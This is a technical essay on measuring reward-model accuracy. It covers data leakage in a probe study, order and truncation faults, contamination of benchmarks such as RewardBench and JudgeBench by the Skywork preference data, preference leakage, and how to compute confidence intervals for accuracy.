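Leakage inflated the linear probe's accuracy. The probe reads the difference between the hidden states of the two replies. Version 1 stored each difference twice, once as chosen minus rejected and once as rejected minus chosen, and then split the data by row. Reversing the difference only flips the sign of this probe's score, so if the probe gets a training row right, it also gets the mirrored test row right, and test accuracy on those mirrored rows is the same as training accuracy on the originals. When Kirin split by pair instead, the probe scored 61.5% (95% confidence interval 60.5 to 62.6).

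The 23-point drop reflects a difference in the amount of data as well as the change of split. The 84.5% came from only 1,000 examples, while the corrected probe trained on 32,000 pairs. Each example consists of 2,048 numbers, and a linear probe with more inputs than examples can fit almost any set of labels unless its settings prevent it. It can't fit 32,000 pairs nearly as closely, so the same row-level split would probably have inflated the accuracy much less with the larger dataset. Kirin does not report that comparison.

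A second probe labelled one reply at a time as chosen or rejected, and leakage lowered its score. Version 1 had stored the two replies of each pair as separate rows and split them independently, so 74% of test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe labelled only 21.75% of test replies correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the data was split by pair, it labelled 54.9% correctly.

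This happens because the two replies share a conversation but have opposite labels. Suppose the training data contains the rejected reply from a long conversation about tax returns. The probe learns that inputs which look like this conversation are "rejected". The chosen reply is in the test set, preceded by almost the same text, so the probe wrongly labels it "rejected" too. If the probe got 54.9% right on replies without a partner in training, it can have got only about 10% right on the others, since the mixture formula then gives 0.74 × 0.10 + 0.26 × 0.549, or roughly 0.217.

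An ordinary reward model mostly avoids this failure because Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so memorizing the conversation they share does not reduce the loss. A model trained to label single responses as good or bad can fail this way.

Together, the two leaks produced a false finding in Version 1, which cited the 63-point gap between the probes as evidence that the language model represents preference as a comparison rather than as a property of each reply. When Kirin trained both probes on clean data and ranked the same pairs with each, the gap was 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.7.

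### Two faults that were not leakage

The evaluator's 95.2% accuracy had a different cause, the order of the replies in the test. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the evaluator takes in two replies together and returns one number, which is positive if it picks the first. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Rerunning that test on all 8,552 pairs of the official test split gave 94.9% accuracy, compared with 19.2% when the preferred reply was always second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picked the first reply in both orders.

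Write s(c, r) for the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) for the score with the rejected reply first. Each pair of scores then splits into two parts:

content part = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

The order part averaged +1.26. If a pair's content part is −0.4, the evaluator slightly favors the wrong reply. But when the preferred reply comes first, the score is −0.4 + 1.26 = 0.86, and the test counts the pair as correct because the score is positive. Judging each pair by its content part alone removes the constant order effect and gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

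The scores from the two orders have to be averaged before deciding which reply won. Averaging the two accuracies instead, 94.9% and 19.2%, gives about 57%, which is also what a test in random order would give. That figure understates what the evaluator learned about content, because the effect of order still outweighs the effect of content in most pairs.

The fault also produced a false story about training. Kirin rescored the evaluator after each pass over the training data:

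| Pass | Preferred reply always first | Both orders averaged | Mean order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Only the order preference rose and fell, but Version 1 attributed the rise and collapse in the left-hand column to training and credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping it at the right moment. Version 1's check for order effects could not have found the problem, because it used a correlation, and adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. The check swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, which looked healthy.

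The other fault made accuracy too low. Version 2 had fixed the split and reported 56.5% accuracy for the linear probe on the hidden states from all four runs through the layers. Inputs were limited to 384 tokens, and the software cut longer conversations at the end, the only place where the two texts in a pair differ. This made the two inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs, and another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave all 649 pairs a score of exactly zero, and the scoring rule counted a pair as correct only if its score was positive, so all of them were counted as wrong.

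The mixture formula applies here too, with an accuracy of zero on the 8.1% of pairs that tied. The probe was right on 61.5% of the remaining 7,351 pairs, so its overall accuracy was 0.919 × 61.5%, or 56.5%. Counting each tie as half correct raises this to 60.6%. If the script had accepted any score of zero or more as correct, the same probe on the same inputs would have scored about 64.6%. Cutting long conversations at the beginning restores the missing replies and also gives 60.6%, although some individual predictions may differ.

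### A test fixed in advance, and the limits of the study

Correcting the probes did not answer the original question, because a linear probe on the difference computes a score for each reply and subtracts one from the other. Kirin therefore compared two small neural networks, one that scores each reply separately and one that takes both replies as input. The second network controls for order by averaging over both orders of the replies.

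After seeing the linear results, but before fitting either network, Kirin fixed the data, the range of settings and a rule for interpreting the outcome, and recorded a hash of the protocol so that any later change would be detectable. If the 95% interval for the joint network's lead was entirely above zero, the lead would count as real. If it was entirely below one point, the result would be "no advantage above one point". Any other result would be unresolved. The joint network scored 65.6% and the other 64.9%, a lead of 0.7 points with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the main result was unresolved. Two secondary comparisons found no advantage above one point. Without the rule, Kirin might have presented the 0.7-point lead as partial support for version 1's claim.

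Only this test had a protocol fixed in advance. Kirin added the half credit for ties, the new truncation and the comparisons with simple rules after finding the earlier faults. An outside reviewer who read a draft of version 3 then found that three of the four probe fits had stopped too early, and Kirin refitted them.

The study has one author and covers one dataset and one family of language models. It trains small classifiers on top of a frozen language model, whereas training a reward model normally updates the language model itself, which gives the reward model far more capacity to memorize. The three faults are real and easy to reproduce in principle, but this study isn't enough to estimate their size in other work.

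The corrected split may not be strict enough either, because Kirin split by pair rather than by conversation. If the 40,000 pairs used for the probes include several from one conversation, some conversations probably have pairs on both sides of the split. A linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs can gain little from that overlap, but a full reward model might gain more.

### How large leakage is elsewhere

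Leakage is common in fields that use machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 papers that document errors in 17 fields, from medicine to political science. All 22 found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. This count is a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. We also can't estimate from it what share of all papers have the problem, since the 22 are not a representative sample.

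Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Mirrored rows are close to their category of duplicates, and pairs that share a prompt belong under "nonindependence between training and test samples". Their example of nonindependence is a study presented as predicting gene mutations in new patients but tested on other samples from patients in the training set. They make one exception, for claims about data with the same dependence. By that standard, a row-level split is legitimate for someone who only wants to fill in missing comparisons among responses already in the training data. Kirin's order and truncation faults arose in the scoring, so they fall outside these types.

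Leakage can distort comparisons between models. Several papers had reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression does. In their case study, Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, and the advantage disappeared.

Few published studies measure the same reward model under both a row-level and a prompt-level split, so the nearest evidence comes from other prediction tasks. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real-world judgments of texts, such as which press releases the news media picked up, and measured the effect of grouping related texts. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts when programmers will delete a line of code. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) classifies disturbances in simulated networks.

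| Source | What the model predicts | What the stricter split keeps together | Looser split | Stricter split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues | How a US agency responded to a public comment | Comments on the same proposed rule | 0.893 | 0.602 |
| Spangher and colleagues | The outcome of one type of tribunal case | Cases from the same petitioner | 0.759 | 0.625 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Whether the news media covered a press release | Releases from the same publisher | 0.675 | 0.605 |
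| *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* | When a line of code disappears | Lines added in the same commit | 0.83 | about 0.75 |
| *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* | The type of disturbance | Snapshots from the same starting condition | 0.960 | 0.945 |

The first three rows are AUCs. The fourth is concordance, a similar measure of how often a model puts two cases in the right order.

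The largest drop occurred because all the comments had the same outcome in 63% of the proceedings with several comments, so a model could usually predict a comment's outcome by recognizing the proceeding. Within a single proceeding, the model did no better than chance. In preference data, however, every pair has one winner and one loser, so recognizing a prompt does not reveal which response won unless the model has also learned something about the responses or about what people wanted from that prompt. I therefore expect shared prompts alone to inflate a reward model's accuracy by much less than 29 points, and shared responses to inflate it more.

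Leakage can also be almost harmless. In the study of simulated networks, the stricter split lowered one method's score by about 1.5 points and the other methods' scores by two points or less. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, found that the effect of memorization varies with the model's capacity and the share of duplicated rows. Reward models built on large language models are probably among the more vulnerable, because they have a lot of capacity.

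A leaky test can also favor the larger of two models because of its greater capacity. In *Refnd* (2026), a neural network's correlation on protein data was 0.065 higher than a linear model's under a random split. The difference fell to 0.022 under stricter separation of similar proteins.

### Checks, in order

The easiest checks need only the data files, so it makes sense to run them before retraining anything. But measuring a leak properly requires a second training run, which should also come early.

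1. Count what crosses the split, as for a grouped split, and record the share of test pairs involved, because that share is λ. In Kirin's case, this count would have exposed the 74% of test replies with a partner in training before anyone interpreted the 21.75%.

2. If anything crosses, retrain on a grouped split and report the change. Keep the number of training and test pairs the same, as the study of simulated networks did, or the change will also reflect the amount of data. Repeat both splits with several random seeds if the budget allows. Small changes mean little: when Kirin scored the same evaluator twice with the same settings, the accuracy moved by 0.55 points, possibly because of rounding. It can also help to make the groups coarser in steps. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, concordance fell from 0.83 to about 0.75 when the split kept each commit together, and to 0.72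 when the test used later data. Splitting by whole software project gave the lowest figures, but that measures how well the model transfers to unfamiliar projects, so a further drop is not necessarily further leakage.

3. Score leaked and clean test pairs separately. This needs no retraining, and *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) shows both its value and its weakness. In that study of systems that detect rule violations, 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data. AUC was 0.956 on the full test set and 0.962 on the clean cases, so there was no sign of inflation overall. In one domain, however, it fell from 0.909 to 0.731, and only 31 clean cases remained there, too few to tell a leak from bad luck. Ranked responses make the shortage worse, because a row-level split leaves almost no test pairs with an unfamiliar prompt. Retraining is then the only option.

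If there are enough clean pairs, a second reward model trained on unrelated data can show whether they are harder than the leaked ones. Suppose the model under test scores 80% on leaked pairs and 70% on clean pairs, while the second model scores 72% and 70%. About two points of the ten-point gap reflect difficulty, and the other eight probably come from leakage.

4. Score every pair in both orders if the model takes in both responses together, and average the scores before picking a winner. A reward model that scores each response separately does not need this check. A quick alternative is to replace the test labels with coin flips and run the usual scoring script, which should return about 50%. Kirin's evaluator, with the "preferred" reply always first, would have scored about 88% on random labels. (It picked the first reply in 94.9% of pairs when that reply was the chosen one and in 80.8%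 when it was the rejected one.)

5. Count the pairs whose two inputs are identical after tokenization and truncation. If there are more than a handful, change the truncation so that the part where the responses differ survives. Count any remaining ties as one half and report how many there are. The coin-flip test catches this fault too, since version 2 of Kirin's probe would have scored about 46% on random labels.

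6. Investigate any result far above or below what other work would lead you to expect. Version 1 claimed that its evaluator beat full reward models, which it put at 72% to 75%. On a dataset where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, 95.2% should have prompted a search for errors. Spangher and colleagues turned this into a working rule. A model of which articles editors put near the top of a news homepage reached an AUC of 0.86, well above a separate estimate of 0.75, and they treated the excess as leakage until they could show otherwise. They then found that 99% of the headlines also appeared as context in some other row.

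Grouping does not remove every possible cause of a surprising result. *RM-R1* (2025) found that in one part of a popular preference dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the chosen ones lacked. A reward model can learn to look for the marker, which works just as well on new prompts from the same source. Comparing the model with simple rules helps find such shortcuts. On Kirin's held-out pairs, always picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, so length alone could not explain the probe's 61.5% accuracy.

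Accuracy below chance can also have causes other than leakage. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a reward model was right on about 70% of test pairs after training on choices between two responses, but on fewer than 50% after training on choices among four. The paper attributes the drop to the standard method of learning rewards from choices.

If the cause is still unclear, a developer can give each prompt a random ranking of its responses, build the pairs from that ranking, and then split and train as before. These random labels contain no information about quality, so an accuracy clearly different from 50% must come from leakage or from the scoring. The imaginary model that memorized only wins and losses would still get 75% on its leaked pairs. Shuffling the labels row by row after building the pairs would hide the leak, because related rows would no longer agree. A result near 50% is weaker evidence,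 since a model may need more passes over the data to memorize random labels than real ones.

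## Overlap between training data and public benchmarks

A grouped split only compares rows within the developer's own dataset, so it cannot show whether that dataset contains prompts from a public benchmark. A reward model can have no leakage in its internal test and still have trained on part of the benchmark its developer reports results on. This contamination is hard to avoid because preference datasets and benchmarks draw on the same public material.

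*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes where the main benchmarks come from. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs from 23 sources. RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect small errors despite differences in style, takes prompts from well-known collections of maths and coding problems. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify which of two responses is factually or logically correct, and many of its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam. People who build training sets also use these collections, or datasets that already include them. A developer who merges more than 40 public datasets, as the Skywork team did for its second series of reward models, can't easily tell where each prompt first appeared.

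### RewardBench prompts in the Skywork data

In the best-documented case, many RewardBench prompts appeared in a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs that Kunlun's Skywork AI team released in 2024. A model trained on the dataset ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard that October. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, found the overlap and posted his script and results under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

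Lambert traced the problem to a subset called Magpie Ultra, whose prompts came from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. The Magpie method gives a chat model the empty template that normally surrounds a user's message, and the model fills in a plausible request. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained the model on some of the benchmark prompts, which it then reproduced. Nobody has confirmed this, but if he is right, benchmark prompts entered the dataset without anyone copying them. He also learned that some RewardBench prompts, which his team had taken from another evaluation set, originally came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

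The script breaks each prompt into every possible run of 7 to 13 consecutive words, and flags a benchmark prompt and a training prompt if they have any run in common. The upper limit doesn't affect what it flags, since two prompts that share 13 consecutive words also share seven. For each match, the script also gives a score, which is the number of runs in common. A single shared passage of L words contains L − 6 runs of seven words, L − 7 runs of eight, and so on down to L − 12 runs of thirteen, so for passages of at least 13 words

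score = 7L − 63

Lambert's three example matches score 2,128, 350 and 294, which correspond to shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words. These passages are almost certainly copied. A score of 1 means only that two prompts share a seven-word phrase.

The script found 673 matching RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark. Maths and code account for 530 of them. Each of the six programming languages has 44 to 53 code matches, so these are probably about fifty problems that RewardBench repeats in every language. The total may also count some prompts twice, because the script searches each training data source separately and adds up the matches.

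*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) ran the same script on two other preference datasets and on version 0.2 of its own dataset, which had the matching Magpie Ultra pairs removed.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

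The cleaning removed 92% of the flagged training prompts but reduced the number of flagged benchmark prompts by only about a third. By the same rule, 15% of RewardBench still matches the cleaned dataset. Removing 4,957 training prompts took only 213 benchmark prompts off the list, which suggests that many of the removed prompts shared a common phrase with the benchmark rather than a whole question.

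The team then retrained its two reward models on version 0.2. The table adds their results on three other benchmarks, from the 2025 report.

| Reward model | Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Version 0.1 | 92.5 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Version 0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Version 0.1 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 68.5 | 65.2 |
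| Gemma 2 27B | Version 0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 |

RewardBench scores rose by about half a point after cleaning, whereas they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the original scores. Liu and colleagues (2024) also removed every remaining match and got nearly identical results. They suggest that the removed pairs expressed different preferences from RewardBench's. A simpler reason for the lack of inflation is that the search found only shared prompts, which by themselves reveal little about which response should win. The Magpie pairs had their own responses, and a separate reward model had chosen the winners.

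RewardBench 2 is a useful comparison because most of its prompts were unpublished when the team built both datasets. If the original RewardBench was contaminated, the version 0.1 models should have done relatively better on it than on RewardBench 2, but the opposite happened for both models. The seven-point fall on RM-Bench is harder to explain. RM-Bench might also have overlapped with the removed pairs, but the larger model lost only 0.9 points after the same cleaning, so the seven-point fall may just be variation between training runs.

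The team reports one run per model and version, without confidence intervals, so half-point changes mean little. The results make large inflation unlikely but can't rule out a small amount. Scoring the flagged and unflagged RewardBench prompts separately would have been a more direct test.

### What n-gram matching misses

The standard way to search for contamination is to compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The developer normalizes the benchmark and the training data, looks up every benchmark n-gram in the training data, and reads a sample of the matches.

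The choice of n is a compromise between false matches and missed ones. With a small n, the search returns stock phrases. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, found three 8-gram matches with a set of 500 maths problems, all common expressions such as "find the value of x such that". A larger n reduces false matches but misses short prompts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) quotes an eight-word RM-Bench prompt, "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?", which a search for 13-grams would not find even if the training data contained an exact copy.

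Rewording defeats the search just as easily. Changing every seventh word of a 30-word prompt (four words in total) leaves no 7-gram intact, and changing two words can remove every 13-gram. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of a test question as contamination, and n-gram matching finds these only by chance. In multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options or writing "a." in place of "A)" can hide a match.

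Lambert's script also doesn't compare responses, so it would miss a benchmark response that appears in the training data with a reworded prompt. A shared response could leak more information than a shared prompt, so the search should cover the prompt and both responses in each pair.

A reward model starts from a language model whose developer may have already trained it on the benchmark's questions. Even a perfect search of the preference data would miss this overlap, and few developers publish their language models' training data.

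Once a search finds matches, the developer can remove them from the training data, the test, or both. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did both in a study of language models. Removing test items takes much less compute because it needs no retraining. In *SRPO*, it lowered the score from 81.2 to 81.0. But, as with leaked pairs, a change in the score may partly reflect how difficult the removed items are.

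### Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork team released its second series of reward models in July 2025. The best one, built on Llama 3.1 8B, is called "40M" after the size of the pool its training pairs came from. It beat every earlier reward model on seven benchmarks, often by a wide margin. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found the results hard to believe. The record on RM-Bench rose from 86% to 96%, and on JudgeBench a small model that reads each response once overtook a model that reasons at length. Wang had a competing interest as the first author of a rival reward model, but his suspicion was reasonable because the Skywork team had not released its training data, so he could not search it for overlap with the benchmarks.

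Wang instead looked for something that only a model familiar with JudgeBench would rely on. JudgeBench adds an instruction to its 154 MMLU-Pro questions to repeat the answer letter five times, such as "KKKKK". He deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, which still contained the answer, and scored five Skywork models on both versions. The last column shows how much of each model's lead over the 50% chance level disappeared.

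| Reward model | Original | Edited | Points lost | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 19% |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 30% |
| Version 0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 65% |
| Version 0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 60% |

All five models lost accuracy, including one trained on version 0.1 of the data, which came out in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench. That model is very unlikely to have trained on JudgeBench, so the edit seems to make the questions harder. This leaves only the 40M model's extra loss to explain. The two oldest models lost a larger share of their accuracy above chance, but they started so close to chance that these shares are very uncertain.

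The best comparison is with the second model in the table, which has the same base model and trained on the same 26 million curated pairs. The 40M model got 21 fewer questions right after the edit, and the other model got seven fewer. These are net figures. The 40M model could have lost 21 correct answers and gained none, or lost 40 and gained 19. Its own drop is clearly above zero even if as many answers as possible changed, but whether it really lost more than its sibling depends on how many did. If changes in the two models are independent, a 95% interval for the extra loss excludes zero only when the models changed their verdicts fewer than about 54 times in total. The minimum is 28. Wang did not publish the verdicts on individual questions, so nobody else can tell which side of 54 the total falls on. (Closely related models probably change on some of the same questions, which would raise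 the threshold.)

If the extra loss is real, the 40M model relies more on the repeated letters than its sibling does, but it may have learned this from other training prompts with the same instruction rather than from JudgeBench. The extra training data also makes simple copying less likely. According to Liu and colleagues (2025), it consists of pairs that their curation had rejected, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. A correctly labelled JudgeBench pair in that data would therefore have taught the model the wrong answer.

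The extra data also raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 84.1% to 86.5%, and on JudgeBench as a whole from 80.0% to 83.4%. RewardBench 2 had been public for only about a month, so older contamination can't easily explain the gain there. Wang concludes only that the 40M model "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data.

Wang also suspected the base model as a source of overlap, because the Llama reward model did much better than the Qwen one after training on the same pairs. He gives gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but these match the scores of the 40M model, which had the extra data. For models trained on the same pairs, the gaps in the 2025 report are 10.2 and 6.6 points. These are still large, but one base model may be better suited to the task.

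### The Skywork team's account

The team does not appear to have answered Wang directly, but a later version of the 2025 report describes its decontamination in detail. The team removed every training pair whose prompt shared a 13-gram with the opening prompt of any benchmark item. It then searched for runs of 5 to 13 words across prompts and responses, and used a language model to identify which matches were real. None of the new matches was contamination. In the original 13-gram search, about 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

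The second search improves on the first because it covers responses and short prompts, and it can catch the many paraphrases that keep at least five consecutive words. But the result depends heavily on the language model's judgment, and the report doesn't give the number of matches the model reviewed or its error rate. That model dates from July 2025, so the team probably ran this search after releasing the reward models.

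The report also contains two tests that don't rely on public reward-model benchmarks. On a private set of human preferences, the V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Language models trained with it also improved more than those trained with the team's older reward models. Both tests support the claim that the V2 series is good, but neither includes the 40M model.

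### Remedies and their costs

A benchmark with new prompts avoids most existing contamination. *RewardBench 2* takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased messages from real users, and it checked that none of its prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. This took a lot of work, including verifying every maths item by hand and reducing about 3,000 candidates to fewer than 1,900 through further filtering and manual checks.

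Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but contamination is not the only possible cause. RewardBench 2 mostly measures best-of-four accuracy, so a model has to win three comparisons instead of one. A model that wins 93.1% of single comparisons would win all three 80.7% of the time if they were independent, and more often if a correct response that wins one comparison tends to win the others. The format alone could therefore account for up to 12 of the 21 points between the smaller version 0.2 model's two scores. RewardBench 2 also has harder questions, and nobody has measured how much of the rest comes from contamination.

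Newly written prompts can also end up in training data once the benchmark's creators publish them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) deals with this by using only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. This rule limits contamination of the base model, but the developer still has to search any preference data collected later for benchmark prompts. The rule also excludes most established benchmarks, which makes the results harder to compare with older work.

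Private test data stays useful longer and need not be expensive. The Skywork team estimates that human annotation costs $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and that fewer than 20 people produced a total of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At those rates, 2,000 pairs would cost $200 to $1,400 and take about a week, although some of the annotators were authors who worked unpaid. The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check the labels or look for flaws in the questions. Someone also has to host the test and run other developers' models on it.

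Publishing the training data lets anyone search for overlap, but it can put honest developers at a disadvantage. RewardBench's leaderboard now flags models known to have trained on the contaminated Skywork data, which Lambert could identify only because its developers had released it. Wang points out that such a flag favors developers who keep their data secret. He proposes labelling every model by how open its developer is about weights and data, which would at least show readers which scores nobody can check.

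Publishing the result for every test item takes almost no effort and would have settled the question about the 54 changes in Wang's test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* already provides per-item results for 188 models on RewardBench 2.

Independent audits would also help, but there seem to be none from 2026 that focus on reward-model benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models, comes closest. It checks training data against 30 benchmarks and uses a language model to decide whether a match gives away the answer. None of the 30 is a reward-model benchmark, but one, MMLU-Pro, is the source of the questions in Wang's test.

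### Preference leakage

A reward model can have an unfair advantage on a benchmark even when its training data and the benchmark have no examples in common. Preference leakage occurs when the model that judges the test is related to the model that produced the training data, either because they are the same model or because one learned from the other. For example, if GPT-4 labels both the training pairs and the test pairs, a reward model that learns GPT-4's preference for a certain style will score well even on new prompts. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) criticises RewardBench for this, arguing that its design favours reward models trained on GPT-4's data.

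The Skywork V2 models may benefit in the same way on RMB, because GPT-4o helped label their training data and RMB's labels come from GPT-4's ratings with human checks. JudgeBench is less exposed because its labels depend on which answer is correct, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its responses (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026).

An n-gram search cannot detect preference leakage, and removing matched prompts does not reduce it. A developer can test on pairs labelled by people or by correctness checks, or relabel a sample of the test set with an unrelated model and see whether the reward models' ranking changes.

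## Computing a confidence interval for one reward model

Even with no leakage or contamination, accuracy on a test set is an estimate, because a different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be. If many people each drew a test set from the same population and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the accuracy for the whole population. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often misread the 95% as the chance that the true value lies in the particular interval they computed.

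The definition assumes that the test set is a random draw from a population. For language-model tests, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines this population as an infinite, unseen supply of similar questions. For a reward model, the population is usually a supply of prompts, and a developer may build a dozen preference pairs from a single prompt.

LegalRewardBench tests whether a reward model picks legal answers that stick to the retrieved documents, and picks refusals when the documents don't contain the answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) report that their best model, a version of Ministral-8B trained with DPO, picked the preferred response in 85.0% of 280 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 80.4% to 88.7%.

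### Three intervals that nearly agree

If a pair counts as 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the model's accuracy is p, the variance of one outcome is p(1 − p). The average of n independent outcomes then has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For LegalRewardBench, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/280) = 0.0213, or 2.1 points. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a bell curve, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. That gives 85.0% ± 4.2 points, or 80.8% to 89.2%. If a share t of the pairs are ties that count as one half, the variance falls to p(1 − p) − t/4, so the plain formula gives an interval that is slightly too wide.

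The Wilson interval uses the same bell curve in a different way. It includes every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and it computes the standard error from that possible accuracy instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, this works out as

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre is 84.5% and the half-width is again 4.2 points, which gives the interval that Franzone and colleagues report. Unlike the plain interval, the Wilson interval cannot extend below 0% or above 100%.

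The percentile bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation.

1. List the n outcomes.
2. Draw n outcomes from the list at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the accuracy of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 accuracies and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

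For 238 correct pairs out of 280, this gives about 80.7% to 88.9%. The result is close to the other two intervals because drawing from a list that is 85% ones is the same as tossing a biased coin 280 times, so the accuracies of the resamples have a standard deviation of exactly √(p(1 − p)/n). The bootstrap therefore assumes independence just as the formula does, and using 10,000 resamples does not correct for related pairs. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions.

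### Small test sets

The intervals differ more when there is little data. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they knew, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per test, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the CLT interval contained it only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the bootstrap interval was also below 95%. The Wilson interval stayed close to its target, as did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on accuracy. The Bayesian interval is easy to compute because its ends are percentiles of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong).

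The CLT interval fails most obviously at a perfect score. LegalRewardBench has seven validation and test pairs in which the rejected response is merely incomplete. If a model gets all seven right, the estimated standard error of its accuracy is zero, and both the CLT and bootstrap intervals run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 65% to 100%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are therefore better choices for reporting accuracy on small subsets.

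On all 280 pairs, the choice of formula moves the ends of the interval by about half a point, and it matters much less than whether the pairs are independent.

### Why related pairs carry less information

Franzone and colleagues started with 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They paired each question with six different sets of documents and had four language models answer every version, which gives 36 possible comparisons per question. After they dropped ties, 1,220 pairs remained. They then made a grouped split of 80/10/10 by question. The 85.0% accuracy was measured on the 280 pairs in the validation and test sets combined, which come from only about 20 questions, with an average of 14 pairs each.

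A reward model tends to get pairs from the same question right or wrong together, because some questions are harder than others and because one badly scored response can make several comparisons wrong, as in the eighteen-pair example.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two pairs from the same question, and suppose that every question has m pairs. In the variance of the average, each pair contributes its own variance, plus ρ times as much for each of the m − 1 other pairs from its question. The result is

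variance = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which comes from survey sampling. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. With ρ = 0 the pairs are independent, and with ρ = 1 the 14 pairs from a question carry no more information than one.

Shared responses can produce a noticeable design effect even when no prompt is harder than any other. If a reward model scores K ranked responses at random, the design effect for all K(K−1)/2 pairs is exactly (2K + 5)/9. This is 1.44 for four responses and 2.56 for nine, so the intervals should be 20% and 60% wider than for independent pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that compares research ideas, has 1,200 pairs from 200 contexts with four ideas each. Resampling whole contexts instead of single pairs widened its intervals by 11% to 27%. Those intervals are for the abilities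 of language models, not for a reward model's accuracy, but the pairs have the same structure.

Uneven groups make the problem worse. If half the questions had 7 pairs and half had 21, the average would still be 14 pairs per question, but a randomly chosen pair would belong to a group of 17.5 pairs on average. The correct value of m in the formula would then be 17.5.

### Miller's clustered standard error

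With the result of every pair in hand, nobody has to guess ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. In his notation, s with subscripts i and c is the score on item i in cluster c, s̄ is the average score, and

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

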